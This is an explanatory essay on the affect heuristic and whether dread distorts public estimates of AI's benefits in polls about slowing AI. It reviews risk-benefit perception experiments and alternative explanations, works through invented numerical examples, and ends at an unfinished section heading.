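# The affect heuristic and public trade-offs between AI's benefits and catastrophic risk

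## The question and the ideas behind it

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how dangerous or useful something is from their overall feeling about it. Someone who likes a technology tends to rate it as both safe and useful, while someone who dislikes it tends to do the reverse. Psychologists developed the idea around 2000, in studies of public attitudes to hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and food preservatives. It matters for artificial intelligence because pollsters now ask ordinary people to weigh AI's promised benefits against its dangers, including human extinction.

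Most people who face such questions choose caution. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of US adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% want companies to build AI slowly even if that delays breakthroughs. Both figures come from trade-off questions, which state a downside of the option they offer. In Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% said AI is developing too quickly in response to a plain question, which states no downside.

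The majority who would accept delay for the sake of safety may have weighed the benefits they would give up and made a choice that reflects coherent values. The affect heuristic suggests that feeling may instead have distorted their estimates of those benefits. If people dread AI, the dread may lower their estimate of what it could achieve, so the breakthroughs that delay would postpone look small. The headline percentages are consistent with both explanations.

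### Affect, risk and benefit

In this literature, affect is much slighter than fear or anger. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues) calls it a "faint whisper of emotion", the quick sense of good or bad that comes with a word like "treasure" or "hate". *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) notes that the term covers both a person's state and a quality the person attaches to an object. The second sense matters more for AI, since someone in an excellent mood can still have a bad feeling about AI.

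A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) propose in *The affect heuristic* that people's mental images of things carry positive and negative tags, and that a person making a judgment consults the whole pool of tags at once. This takes less effort than listing pros and cons or searching memory for examples, especially when the question is complicated or the person has little attention to give it. Both conditions seem to apply to a survey question such as "Is AI good for society?", because the subject is complicated and a respondent halfway through a survey may not think about it for long.

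Perceived risk and perceived benefit are what people say about a thing's dangers and advantages, usually on a rating scale. They are not measurements of actual harm or gain, and it is not always clear what they measure. "Risk" can mean the likelihood of a harm, its severity, or a mixture of the two. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, computes perceived risk as the average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements. One is that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three are that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the USA, or future generations. The average is not a probability. Someone who half agrees with every statement gets a 4, as does someone who is certain of eventual extinction but sees no danger to anyone now alive.

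Catastrophic risk is the narrower idea, the chance that AI causes mass death or human extinction. Surveys define its scope differently. The forced-choice questions in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, refer to "extreme risks" and describe them more by cause than by death toll, as AI creating bioweapons or evading human control. The Gallup question about safety rules doesn't mention catastrophe, so a respondent might support those rules while thinking of stolen bank details.

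Perceived risk and perceived benefit tend to move in opposite directions, a pattern known as the inverse relation. Finucane and colleagues argue that actual risk and benefit probably go together to some extent, because societies tend to forbid activities that are both very dangerous and useless. Something other than the facts may therefore explain the opposite pattern in people's ratings. A single good or bad feeling that influences both ratings would produce it. The affect heuristic got its name from the experiments they ran to test this explanation.

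### Estimates and values

A poll question about slowing AI down records a single answer that combines two judgments. One is an estimate of how large AI's medical benefits will be, and events will show some estimates to be better than others. The other is a value judgment about how much a benefit of that size should count against a chance of catastrophe, and two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it.

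A simple rule keeps them apart:

**support = (weight on benefit × judged benefit) − (weight on risk × judged risk)**

Here "support" means support for developing AI quickly. The judged benefit and risk are estimates, rated from 0 to 10, and the weights reflect the person's values. A person favours speed if the total is positive and delay if it is negative.

Ruth and Daniel are two invented people who both give benefit a weight of 1 and rate the risk of catastrophe at 2. Ruth thinks AI will do a great deal for medicine and rates its benefit at 8. She also thinks almost nothing could make up for a catastrophe, so she gives risk a weight of 5. Her support comes to 8 − (5 × 2) = −2, and she favours delay.

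Daniel minds catastrophe less than Ruth does and gives risk a weight of 3. If he had considered the medical evidence calmly, he too would have rated the benefit at 8. His support would then have been 8 − (3 × 2) = +2, and he would have favoured speed. But AI fills him with dread, which has lowered his rating of the benefit to 4. His support is therefore 4 − (3 × 2) = −2, so he favours delay by the same margin as Ruth.

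Ruth and Daniel give the same answer in a poll. Ruth's caution expresses her values, while Daniel's comes from an affective distortion, a change in his estimate caused by feeling rather than by evidence about the benefit. If he learned this, he would presumably want to change his answer, whereas Ruth would have no reason to change hers.

The example leaves Daniel's rating of the risk unchanged, but the affect heuristic predicts that dread affects his ratings of both risk and benefit. If dread also raised his judged risk from 2 to 3, his support would fall to 4 − 9 = −5, and he would appear to oppose speed more firmly than Ruth.

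Asking each of them to rate the benefit would help a pollster tell the two apart, but only partly. A third person might give the same 4 as Daniel after careful thought, because she expects clinical trials to hold new drugs back however clever the software becomes. Daniel's 4 is a distortion because he would have given an 8 without the dread, and a pollster can't learn that from a single rating.

The same difficulty affects a seemingly reassuring finding. In a survey from early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, though only 17% expected a positive effect on the country. Clearly, many people can feel gloomy about AI in general and still expect a particular benefit from it, which is closer to Ruth's pattern than Daniel's. But the 57% figure might have been higher in a population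 that felt no dread.

Feeling can also distort a person's ratings without changing which side they favour. Suppose dread pulled Ruth's benefit rating down from 8 to 4 as well. Her support would drop from −2 to −6, and she would favour delay either way. Evidence that feeling has biased people's estimates is therefore not enough to show that it produced the majority for caution. Enough people would also have to be near the point where the answer flips. The bias can also favour speed. Without excitement, an enthusiast with Daniel's weights and a benefit rating of 8 might rate the risk at 4 and favour delay (8 − 12 = −4). If excitement lowers the risk rating to 2, the same person favours speed (8 − 6 = 2).

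Researchers fit rules of roughly this form to survey data. *Mapping acceptance* (Brauner, 2024) describes a regression that predicts people's overall evaluation of medical technologies from perceived risk and perceived utility. It accounted for well over 90% of the variation between technologies, with utility counting for more than risk. The rule is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but it leaves out a good deal, including whom people trust and who would receive the gains. It also doesn't specify which benefits to count. Delay postpones AI's benefits but doesn't necessarily cancel them, so a trade-off question should count only the part that delay would lose. A respondent could rate AI's medical promise at 10, believe that a slower pace would lose very little of it, and favour delay without any unusual fear of catastrophe or distortion in their judgment.

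### Correlation across items and across people

Much of the evidence on the affect heuristic consists of correlations between risk ratings and benefit ratings. A correlation ranges from −1, where one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to +1, where they rise together in a straight line. Researchers can compute the correlation from the same ratings in more than one way, and the results may differ.

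A correlation across items uses the average ratings of many technologies and shows whether the technologies people find riskier on average are also those they find less beneficial. A correlation across people uses individual ratings of one technology and shows whether the people who find it riskier also find it less beneficial. The invented ratings below show how much the two correlations can differ. Each cell gives risk first and benefit second, both out of 10.

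| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 1 / 7 | 2 / 8 | 3 / 9 | 2 / 8 |
| Cigarettes | 7 / 1 | 8 / 2 | 9 / 3 | 8 / 2 |
| AI, version A | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| AI, version B | 2 / 8 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 2 | 5 / 5 |

Across vaccines, cigarettes and version A of the AI ratings, average benefit falls from 8 to 5 to 2 as average risk rises from 2 to 5 to 8, so the correlation across items is −1. Within the AI row, however, Cleo rates AI as both riskier and more beneficial than Ana does, and the correlation across people is +1. Cleo's view makes sense if she expects AI to become very powerful, for good and ill, while Ana expects it to have little effect.

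Replacing version A with version B leaves the averages unchanged, and the correlation across items is still −1. But Ana now likes AI and Cleo dreads it, and the correlation across people changes from +1 to −1. Someone who saw only the averages could not tell which version was true.

Real data show a milder form of the same gap. In one of Finucane and colleagues' experiments, students rated 23 hazards without a time limit. The correlation across hazards was −0.75, but the correlations across people, calculated separately for each hazard, averaged only −0.12. Gaps like this arise partly because averaging removes disagreements between individuals. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) warn that averaging inflates the relationships researchers find in risk-perception data. They also found that comparing participants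 instead of hazards had a separate and similarly large effect.

The correlation across people is the more relevant of the two to the dispute about AI, because the suspicion is that the people who fear AI most also underrate its benefits. The fact that cigarettes get worse ratings than vaccines on both risk and benefit has no bearing on this. But even a strong negative correlation across people would not prove the suspicion right. Cleo in version B might rate AI's benefits lower because she dreads AI, or she might have read different evidence from Ana and become more pessimistic about both risks and benefits.

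The affect heuristic is a claim about changes within one person. It implies that if Cleo's dread lifted, her rating of the benefit would rise. Comparisons between people can be very misleading about changes within a person. In Hamaker's example, which *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* repeats, faster typists tend to make fewer errors than slower ones, presumably because they are better at typing, but any given typist who speeds up makes more. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, collect many such reversals and quote the principle that "correlations at one level pose no constraint on correlations at another level". To learn whether Cleo's feeling affects her estimate, researchers have to change the feeling and measure whether the estimate changes.

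### What "coherent" requires

A person's trade-offs are coherent if some stable combination of beliefs and values could produce all of their choices. A single poll answer always meets this weak requirement because some beliefs and values will fit it, but two or more answers can conflict. For example, someone might reject a cure for cancer at a 1% chance of catastrophe, then accept the same cure at a 5% chance of the same catastrophe. No stable outlook could produce both answers, except perhaps one that favors the catastrophe. A person is also incoherent if they change their answer when a pollster rewords the question without changing its substance.

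An extreme position can be coherent. For example, a person can consistently refuse any chance of human extinction, however small the chance and whatever the reward, but should then be just as strict about extinction risks from engineered viruses or nuclear war.

More importantly, people can answer consistently even when their beliefs are false. A man convinced that AI can contribute nothing to medicine will favour delay whenever a pollster leaves him to estimate the medical benefit, and his answers will all agree. Similarly, as long as Daniel's dread is steady, he will keep rating the benefit at 4 and his choices will be consistent. Consistent poll answers therefore would not rule out affective distortion, and inconsistent answers would not prove it, since people also contradict themselves when they are bored, confused by the question, or unused to thinking about small probabilities.

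Break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which a given benefit is just worth taking under stated values, is useful for testing coherence. A coherent person should accept the benefit below that point and refuse it above. The rule gives a rough equivalent, the level of judged risk at which support is zero, which is the weighted benefit divided by the weight on risk. For Ruth that is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. For Daniel it would have been 8 ÷ 3, about 2.7, but his lowered rating of the benefit brings it down to 4 ÷ 3, about 1.3. Both judge the risk to be 2, which was above Ruth's limit all along but is above Daniel's only because dread lowered his limit. These are points on a rating scale, and a 2 out of 10 corresponds to no particular probability, so a survey has to state the odds to find anyone's actual break-even risk.

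## Experiments on how feelings shape judgments of risk and benefit

Daniel's story depends on the assumption that dread can lower a person's estimate of a benefit. Psychologists arrived at this idea by asking people to rate long lists of hazards.

### The pattern that needs explaining

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Later papers often cite this study, apparently by mistake, as evidence of an inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. Finucane and colleagues, for instance, list it among the studies in which people saw less risk in the things they thought more beneficial. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans and found no significant correlation between the average risk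 and average benefit of the 30 items. They report that the 1978 data showed none either.

The ratings of individual items only partly fit the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. American respondents rated vaccinations high on benefit and low on risk, and smoking low on benefit and high on risk, as the relation predicts. But they rated surgery, police work, fire fighting and motor vehicles as both useful and dangerous, and food colouring and spray cans as neither.

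Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, provided better evidence for the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They measured it in two ways, found it robust, and tied it to how much people liked or disliked each item overall. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate the risks and benefits of 24 activities and found a very strong inverse relation in the individual ratings.

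The *Reply to decision letter reviews* for a planned replication says the 1978 design missed the inverse relation partly because it used few items. That can't be the whole explanation. With 30 items, the margin of error around a correlation near zero is roughly 0.36 either way, so Fox-Glassman and Weber could have missed a mild inverse relation, but hardly one as strong as the −0.75 that Finucane's students produced without a time limit. The choice of items probably matters too. Finucane's list of 23 includes cigarettes and solar power, which fit the inverse relation, and leaves out surgery, police work and fire fighting, which don't.

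The instructions also differed. In the 1978 design, one group rated only risk and another only benefit, and the researchers told both groups to give gross amounts. People rating the benefits of swimming, for example, had to ignore drownings. Without that instruction, people asked how beneficial something is may well rate its net benefit.

Such "net" answers would produce an inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings even if feelings played no part. Suppose five people all think a technology's gross benefit is 8 out of 10, but they rate its risk at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If each subtracts the risk before reporting the benefit, they will rate the benefit at 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The correlation across people is −1, even though all five agree about the gross benefit and nobody's estimate is distorted. Finucane and colleagues concede that Alhakami and Slovic's design could not rule out this explanation.

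*Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (Chambers, 2022) recommended accepting a replication plan that would allow a direct comparison, with one group rating both risk and benefit and separate groups rating one each. Fox-Glassman, who reviewed the plan, also noted that people might judge risks by lives lost and benefits by economic gains, in which case a 6 for risk and a 6 for benefit would not represent equal amounts. The ratings could still be correlated, since a correlation only requires that people use each scale consistently. But nobody can conclude from the ratings alone that the public thinks a technology's risks exceed its benefits.

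Bans on dangerous, useless things could make actual risk and benefit positively correlated, as Finucane and colleagues suppose. For example, if four kinds of technology are equally common, one for each combination of high or low risk with high or low benefit, the correlation between actual risk and actual benefit is 0. Banning the high-risk, low-benefit kind raises the correlation among the remaining three to +0.5, because every remaining high-risk technology also has high benefit.

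This argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement, and cigarettes are an obvious exception. It also applies only to things that have already been through the filter. Governments are still deciding what to do about AI, so the argument gives little reason to expect AI's actual risks and benefits to go together. Cleo's expectation that AI will be very powerful seems a better reason.

### Rating hazards against the clock

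Finucane and colleagues wanted to know whether people's ratings of risk and benefit came from a feeling or from subtracting risks from benefits. They reasoned that subtraction takes thought, whereas a feeling comes almost at once. They therefore expected people in a hurry to rely more on feeling and to show a stronger inverse relation between their ratings of risk and benefit.

The researchers recruited 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia and randomly gave 28 of them a time limit. Each student rated 23 items on a 7-point scale for their risk to Australian society and, in a separate pass, for their benefit. Half the students did the two passes in the reverse order. Students with the limit saw a clock run down from green to red over 5.2 seconds, after which a yellow sign flashed and the computer beeped until they clicked. The other 26 could take as long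 as they wanted.

The results depend a good deal on which correlation one looks at.

| Correlation between risk and benefit | Time limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Across 23 hazards, using average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across 21 hazards, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Within one person, over 21 hazards (mean) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, for one hazard (mean) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

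Time pressure barely changed the correlations across hazards. The average ratings already showed a strong inverse relation between risk and benefit, partly because cigarettes really are high in risk and low in benefit, while solar power is the opposite.

For each student, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings, which is negative if the student tended to rate riskier items as less beneficial. It was negative for 27 of the 28 hurried students and 22 of the 26 others. The mean correlation was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others. This difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p of about 0.05) in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.1, which most psychologists would not accept as evidence of a difference.

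The correlations across people between perceived risk and perceived benefit changed most, becoming more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 with the time limit and +0.07 without it. Hurried students who thought alcohol riskier therefore tended to think it less beneficial, while the two opinions were almost unrelated among unhurried students. The differences were also significant for water fluoridation, chemical plants, natural gas and pesticides, but not for the other 18 items. For mobile phones and microwave ovens, the inverse relation was weaker under time pressure. The correlation for nuclear power, the item most like a catastrophic risk, went from −0.07 without the limit to −0.30 with it, but with so few students this difference could easily be chance.

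Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the overall change, because random clicking would pull the correlations towards zero, and time pressure moved most of them away from it. But the hurried students were only slightly faster than the others. They took about 101 seconds over the risk ratings, compared with about 127 for the others, or roughly 4.4 and 5.5 seconds per item. Because both groups answered within seconds, the experiment gives little idea of what people would say about a technology after thinking about it for ten minutes.

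The researchers also didn't measure what the students felt. They inferred that feeling had more influence because the students had less time, but time pressure may have had some other effect. A student in a rush might take "How beneficial is it?" to mean "Is it a good thing?" and give an overall judgment without subtracting the risks from the benefits.

### Reading about only the risks or only the benefits

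The second experiment used a different method to test whether people consult an overall feeling when they judge both risk and benefit. If they do, anything that improves the feeling should improve both judgments. A text showing that nuclear power is safe should make people think it is more useful, even if the text doesn't mention any uses, and a text showing that it is useful should make people think it is safer.

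Finucane and colleagues tested this on undergraduates at the University of Oregon. (Their paper gives the number as both 213 and 219, but 213 is probably a slip because the four group sizes add up to 219.) The students first rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives to US society on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated everything again. One group read only that the risks were high, another only that the risks were low, a third only that the benefits were high, and a fourth only that the benefits were low. The researchers told the students that the other side existed but that the texts would not cover it.

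After students read the low-risk text about nuclear power, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text was about risk. This rise of 0.77 was nearly as large as the 0.87 fall in the risk rating.

For each of the 12 combinations of three technologies and four kinds of text, the researchers calculated how reliably the text had changed the rating it was about, either risk or benefit, and how reliably it had changed the other rating. The correlation between these two sets of numbers was −0.75, so when a text raised one rating, the other generally fell, and vice versa. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts about nuclear power and food preservatives, which did not make people think those technologies were riskier.

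A correlation across 12 averages can make individual responses look much more consistent than they were. Each of the 219 students read three texts, for a total of 657 attempts to change a student's mind. In half of these attempts, the student moved the relevant rating in the intended direction. A third had no effect on that rating, and 16% moved it in the opposite direction. Among the successful attempts, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in only about 149 of the 657 attempts, or 23%.

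This is still evidence of a real tendency. When the text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction about twice as often as in the opposite direction. When the text did not change the first rating, the two were much closer, at 20% and 15%. Ratings presumably drift a little whenever people give them twice. Drift alone would not favour one direction, but it's hard to say how much of the movement it caused because no group read a neutral text.

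An analytical reader could draw conclusions about benefit from a text about risk, though Finucane and colleagues thought that such a reader would leave the benefit rating unchanged because nothing in the text bears on it. The low-risk text about nuclear power describes at length how the federal government monitors the industry heavily and keeps its own regulators at every plant. Someone might infer that a government would not go to this trouble for an industry of little value. The high-risk text describes waste that needs protection for thousands of years. Storing it for that long is expensive, so a reader could reasonably lower their estimate of the net economic benefit without feeling any dread.

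The texts about benefit also contain hints about risk. In the high-benefit text, nuclear power supplies a substantial share of American electricity, so a reader might suppose that it can't be very dangerous. In the low-benefit text, it supplies only a small percentage. A smaller industry exposes fewer people to its hazards, which is a reason to lower the risk rating, but the affect heuristic predicts that the rating will rise. This might be why the low-benefit text about nuclear power did not have the predicted effect.

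Net answers are also a problem in this experiment. People who subtract risks when they rate a technology's benefits should give a higher rating after learning that the risks are low, and the affect heuristic predicts the same increase. The question did little to discourage net answers, since it asked how beneficial a technology was "in general" to society "as a whole". The experiment shows that information about either risk or benefit can change judgments of the other, but it is much weaker evidence that feeling connects them.

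### A larger replication

For two decades, the evidence from the second experiment consisted of a correlation across 12 data points, drawn from a couple of hundred students. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) then repeated the experiment with the original texts in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. Two teams separately recruited Americans and Britons online and registered their plans in advance. They excluded, among others, anyone who had guessed the hypothesis, which makes it less likely that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final sample was 1,552 people, half from each country.

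The original analysis gave correlations of −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the Britons, stronger than the −0.75 in the first study. Each of the 12 points measures how reliable an average change is, and averages are steadier in a larger sample, so the stronger correlations do not show that individuals were more consistent.

Counting how often a text "worked" treats three answers from the same person as independent evidence, and a change of one point the same as a change of six. Efendic and colleagues therefore added mixed-effects models, which keep the size of each change and allow for different starting points among people and technologies. On average, a text saying that a quality was high rather than low raised the rating of that quality by 2.56 points out of 10 and lowered the rating of the other quality by 1.15 points. This spillover was a little under half the size of the direct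 effect.

It was far from even across the four kinds of text, as the average changes show.

| Message of the text | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their benefit ratings, so the text worked as intended. But their risk ratings did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may arouse more feeling than information about benefit. They also suggest that people have some sense of how the world works and know that useless things are seldom very dangerous. Either explanation would require amending the affect heuristic, because in its simple form a worse impression should worsen both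 judgments, whatever caused that impression.

The case most relevant to AI, bad news about risk, had the largest effect. In the replication, it lowered people's benefit ratings by about a point, whereas Daniel's dread lowered his by 4. If his benefit rating had fallen by only about a point, from 8 to 7, and his risk rating had stayed at 2, his support would be 7 − 6 = +1 and he would still favour speed.

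One paragraph about food preservatives is a poor stand-in for years of alarming films and headlines, and long-standing dread could have a larger effect. The effect of a paragraph may also wear off by the next day. The experiments can't show whether it does, because participants gave their second ratings straight after reading. The results do suggest that a spillover of this size would mainly change the answers of people who were already close to indifferent.

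The replication leaves the role of feeling as uncertain as before. Efendic and colleagues say that neither they nor Finucane's team showed affect to be the link between the two judgments. In an exploratory analysis, they found that the change in the first rating statistically accounted for part of the change in the second. One would expect this result whether people reasoned from risk to benefit or the first change affected the second through a feeling. They also suggest that many people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the inverse relation would partly reflect how people understand the words.

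Efendic and colleagues report that King and Slovic found the inverse relation between judged risk and benefit in 2014 for novel products, using a method similar to Finucane's. New products are a useful case because people have had little time to learn the facts about them. In 2020, Skagerlund and colleagues extended the finding to many more hazards and technologies and linked the correlation to cognitive reflection, the ability to stop and check an answer that comes quickly to mind. This link fits the idea of a mental shortcut, though people who differ in cognitive reflection are likely to differ in other ways, such as education. Raue and colleagues failed to find the inverse relation in 2019, so it is common but evidently not universal.

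### Changing the feeling itself

Researchers can test whether feelings affect judgments of a technology by changing people's feelings without giving them new facts about it, for example by altering their mood. Someone who has just had bad news from a friend has learned nothing about natural gas, so if their ratings of natural gas change, their mood is a likely cause.

Efendic and colleagues asked their American participants how pleasant they were feeling. Among those in a more pleasant mood, a change in either the risk or the benefit rating went with a somewhat larger opposite change in the other. The researchers suggest that contented people may think less carefully and rely more on shortcuts. The result is fragile (p = 0.025). It came from a model that also tested alertness and its combinations with mood, and very few participants were in a bad mood. The researchers also measured mood without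 manipulating it, so other differences between cheerful and gloomy people may explain the result.

Västfjäll and colleagues manipulated mood in an earlier study, in 2014, and got a different result. Efendic and colleagues report that negative mood strengthened the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit and raised perceived risk. Pleasant and unpleasant moods may both make people rely more on feeling, perhaps for different reasons. But nobody would have predicted both findings from the affect heuristic alone, and these results don't really test a theory that can accommodate a stronger relation in either mood.

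In another experiment that Efendic and colleagues cite, Keller and colleagues (2006) found that people perceived more risk after seeing photographs of houses in flooded regions. These pictures arouse feeling, but they also supply information about what floods do, and vivid examples may make a danger seem more likely because they are easy to recall.

Other experiments change people's feelings with almost no information. Slovic and colleagues describe one in which Winkielman and others showed participants a smiling face, a frowning face or a plain shape for 1/250 of a second, too briefly for anyone to recognise it. Participants then saw a Chinese character and rated how much they liked it, giving higher ratings to characters that came after a smile. In a study by Sherman and colleagues, participants learned meanings for Chinese characters, some pleasant, such as "beauty", and some unpleasant,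 such as "disease". When choosing between characters, they picked the ones with pleasant meanings 70% of the time. The researchers then told them that the true meanings were neutral words like "desk". Participants learned the new meanings but kept their earlier preferences.

The second result shows that a feeling can apparently outlast the belief that produced it, which is a little worrying for anyone who hopes to correct public opinion with facts. Still, these participants were reporting how much they liked a symbol, which has no right or wrong answer. People may be more willing to revise a factual estimate, such as how many lives AI will save, when the evidence changes.

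Slovic and colleagues also report a gambling experiment. Some participants rated the attractiveness of a bet that offered a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and no chance of losing money. They gave it an average of 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20. Others rated the same bet with a 5-cent loss in the remaining 29 cases out of 36. This bet is strictly worse, yet its average rating was 14.9. The researchers then offered 96 students a choice between one of these bets and a guaranteed $2. Only 33% chose the bet when it had no penalty, compared with 61% when it did.

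Slovic and colleagues argue that people find it hard to judge whether $9 on its own is a lot or a little. Next to a loss of 5 cents, it is obviously good, and that feeling makes the whole bet attractive. Different students saw the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and presumably few would have chosen the bet with the loss if they had seen both side by side.

Unlike Daniel, who misjudged the size of a benefit, the students knew the exact odds and sums of money. In terms of the simple rule, their estimates were correct, but the weight they put on $9 changed with what was printed beside it. Feeling can therefore make people's trade-offs incoherent without changing their estimates of risk and benefit, and a survey that checked only those estimates would miss the incoherence.

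## Other explanations, and whether relying on feeling is a mistake

Finucane's experiments and the larger replication don't establish whether a feeling connects people's judgments of risk and benefit. At least five other processes could produce an inverse relation between those judgments, and some of them wouldn't distort people's estimates of AI's benefits.

### Net answers and loose words

People who report a lower benefit for a technology because of its risks, like the five people in the earlier example, may also report a lower risk because they think the technology is worth having. When people do both, even partial discounting has a large effect. Suppose each of four people reports a benefit equal to the gross benefit minus half the gross risk, and a risk equal to the gross risk minus half the gross benefit.

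| | Gross benefit | Gross risk | Reported benefit | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation across people between gross benefit and gross risk is 0. Between the reported figures it is −0.8.

If this explanation is right, the inverse relation should weaken when researchers ask for gross amounts. The 1978 study did ask for them, and its average ratings showed no inverse relation, though the choice of items may also explain that. The replication of Finucane's second experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. If people subtract benefits when rating risks and risks when rating benefits, they should report more risk after learning that a technology has little benefit, but the participants didn't. If they subtract only when rating benefits, learning that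 the benefits are high shouldn't change their risk ratings, but it lowered them.

Efendic and colleagues suggest that people hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". If so, people who rate both risk and benefit are giving the same overall judgement twice rather than estimating either one. *Rational Actors and Rational Fools* (Slovic, 2000) mentions a related idea, the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis's "attitude heuristic", in which people use a general like or dislike to sort things into favourable and unfavourable classes.

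Questions about concrete quantities should expose this habit, because "How many people does it kill each year?" is hard to mistake for "Is it bad?" Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, describes research in which laypeople's estimates of annual deaths were close to experts' estimates, but their ratings of "risk" differed significantly. Slovic's group eventually listed 18 other considerations behind lay ratings, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it is catastrophic or chronic. "Risk" evidently means more to laypeople than a number of deaths. But these considerations are much more specific than badness, so the finding supports only part of the explanation.

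If Daniel answers in this way, his 4 for AI's benefit was not an estimate. He and Ruth might give the same figure if a pollster asked them how many diseases AI will help cure by 2040.

### Trust in the people in charge

Most people know little about how a pesticide or an AI model works, so they may judge it by their opinion of the people who make and regulate it. Someone who trusts AI companies and regulators will expect them to put the technology to good use and catch dangerous faults. Someone who distrusts them will expect a few people to keep the gains and the companies to skimp on safety.

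Suppose trusting people expect, on average, a benefit of 7 and a risk of 3, while distrusting people expect a benefit of 4 and a risk of 7. Individuals in each group differ from these averages by a point in either direction.

| | Benefit / risk ratings of four people |
|---|---|
| Trusting | 6 / 2, 6 / 4, 8 / 2, 8 / 4 |
| Distrusting | 3 / 6, 3 / 8, 5 / 6, 5 / 8 |

The two ratings are unrelated within each group. Across all eight people, their correlation is −0.74, even though nobody in the example has any feeling about the technology itself.

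If trust explains the inverse relation, the relation should weaken among people who trust the authorities equally. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, tested this by surveying University of Zürich students about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit weakened once they accounted for trust. They propose that people trust those who seem to share their values. Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, tested a similar model for gene technology, in which trust raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk, and these perceptions determine whether people accept the technology.

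A survey of this kind can't establish whether trust or feeling came first. A student may distrust the operators of nuclear power because she dreads it, and a statistical adjustment for trust would then also remove part of the effect of feeling. An experiment could do better by describing the same technology to everyone and changing only who runs it. If trust matters, ratings of both risk and benefit should change.

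Distrust does not necessarily distort judgment. The belief that a company will cut corners is a prediction about its conduct, and the company's record may support it. Someone who favours delay for this reason differs from both Ruth and Daniel, because their low estimate of the benefits comes from distrust rather than from dread or an unusual weight on catastrophe. Better evidence about the company or better regulation could change this person's mind.

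### Inferring benefit from risk

People may also have good reason to infer a technology's risks from its benefits, or its benefits from its risks. A program that misreads medical scans is both dangerous and useless, because the same mistakes cause both problems.

Suppose half of such programs are well made, with a benefit of 8, and half are badly made, with a benefit of 4. A person who knows nothing else about a program should expect a benefit of 6. The person then learns that it has seriously harmed a patient, which happens with 10% of the well-made programs and 40% of the badly made ones. The program is now four times as likely to be badly made as well made, and its expected benefit falls to (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 8) = 4.8. This drop of 1.2 points involves no feeling, yet it is slightly larger than the average drop that bad news about risk caused in the replication.

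If people reason about an AI system's benefits from its dangers, their conclusion should depend on the kind of danger. News that a system is unreliable is a reason to think it less useful, but news that it can design a dangerous virus is a reason to think it more useful, because the same skill could help to design a vaccine. The affect heuristic instead predicts that both kinds of news will make people rate the system's benefits lower.

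This difference matters for catastrophic risk. If people fear AI because they expect it to become extremely capable, they should often expect large benefits too, as Cleo did in version A of the earlier example. If the people who most fear catastrophe also expect few benefits, this reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They might still distrust the companies, or doubt that society could make use of a technology it can't control.

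### Cultural worldviews

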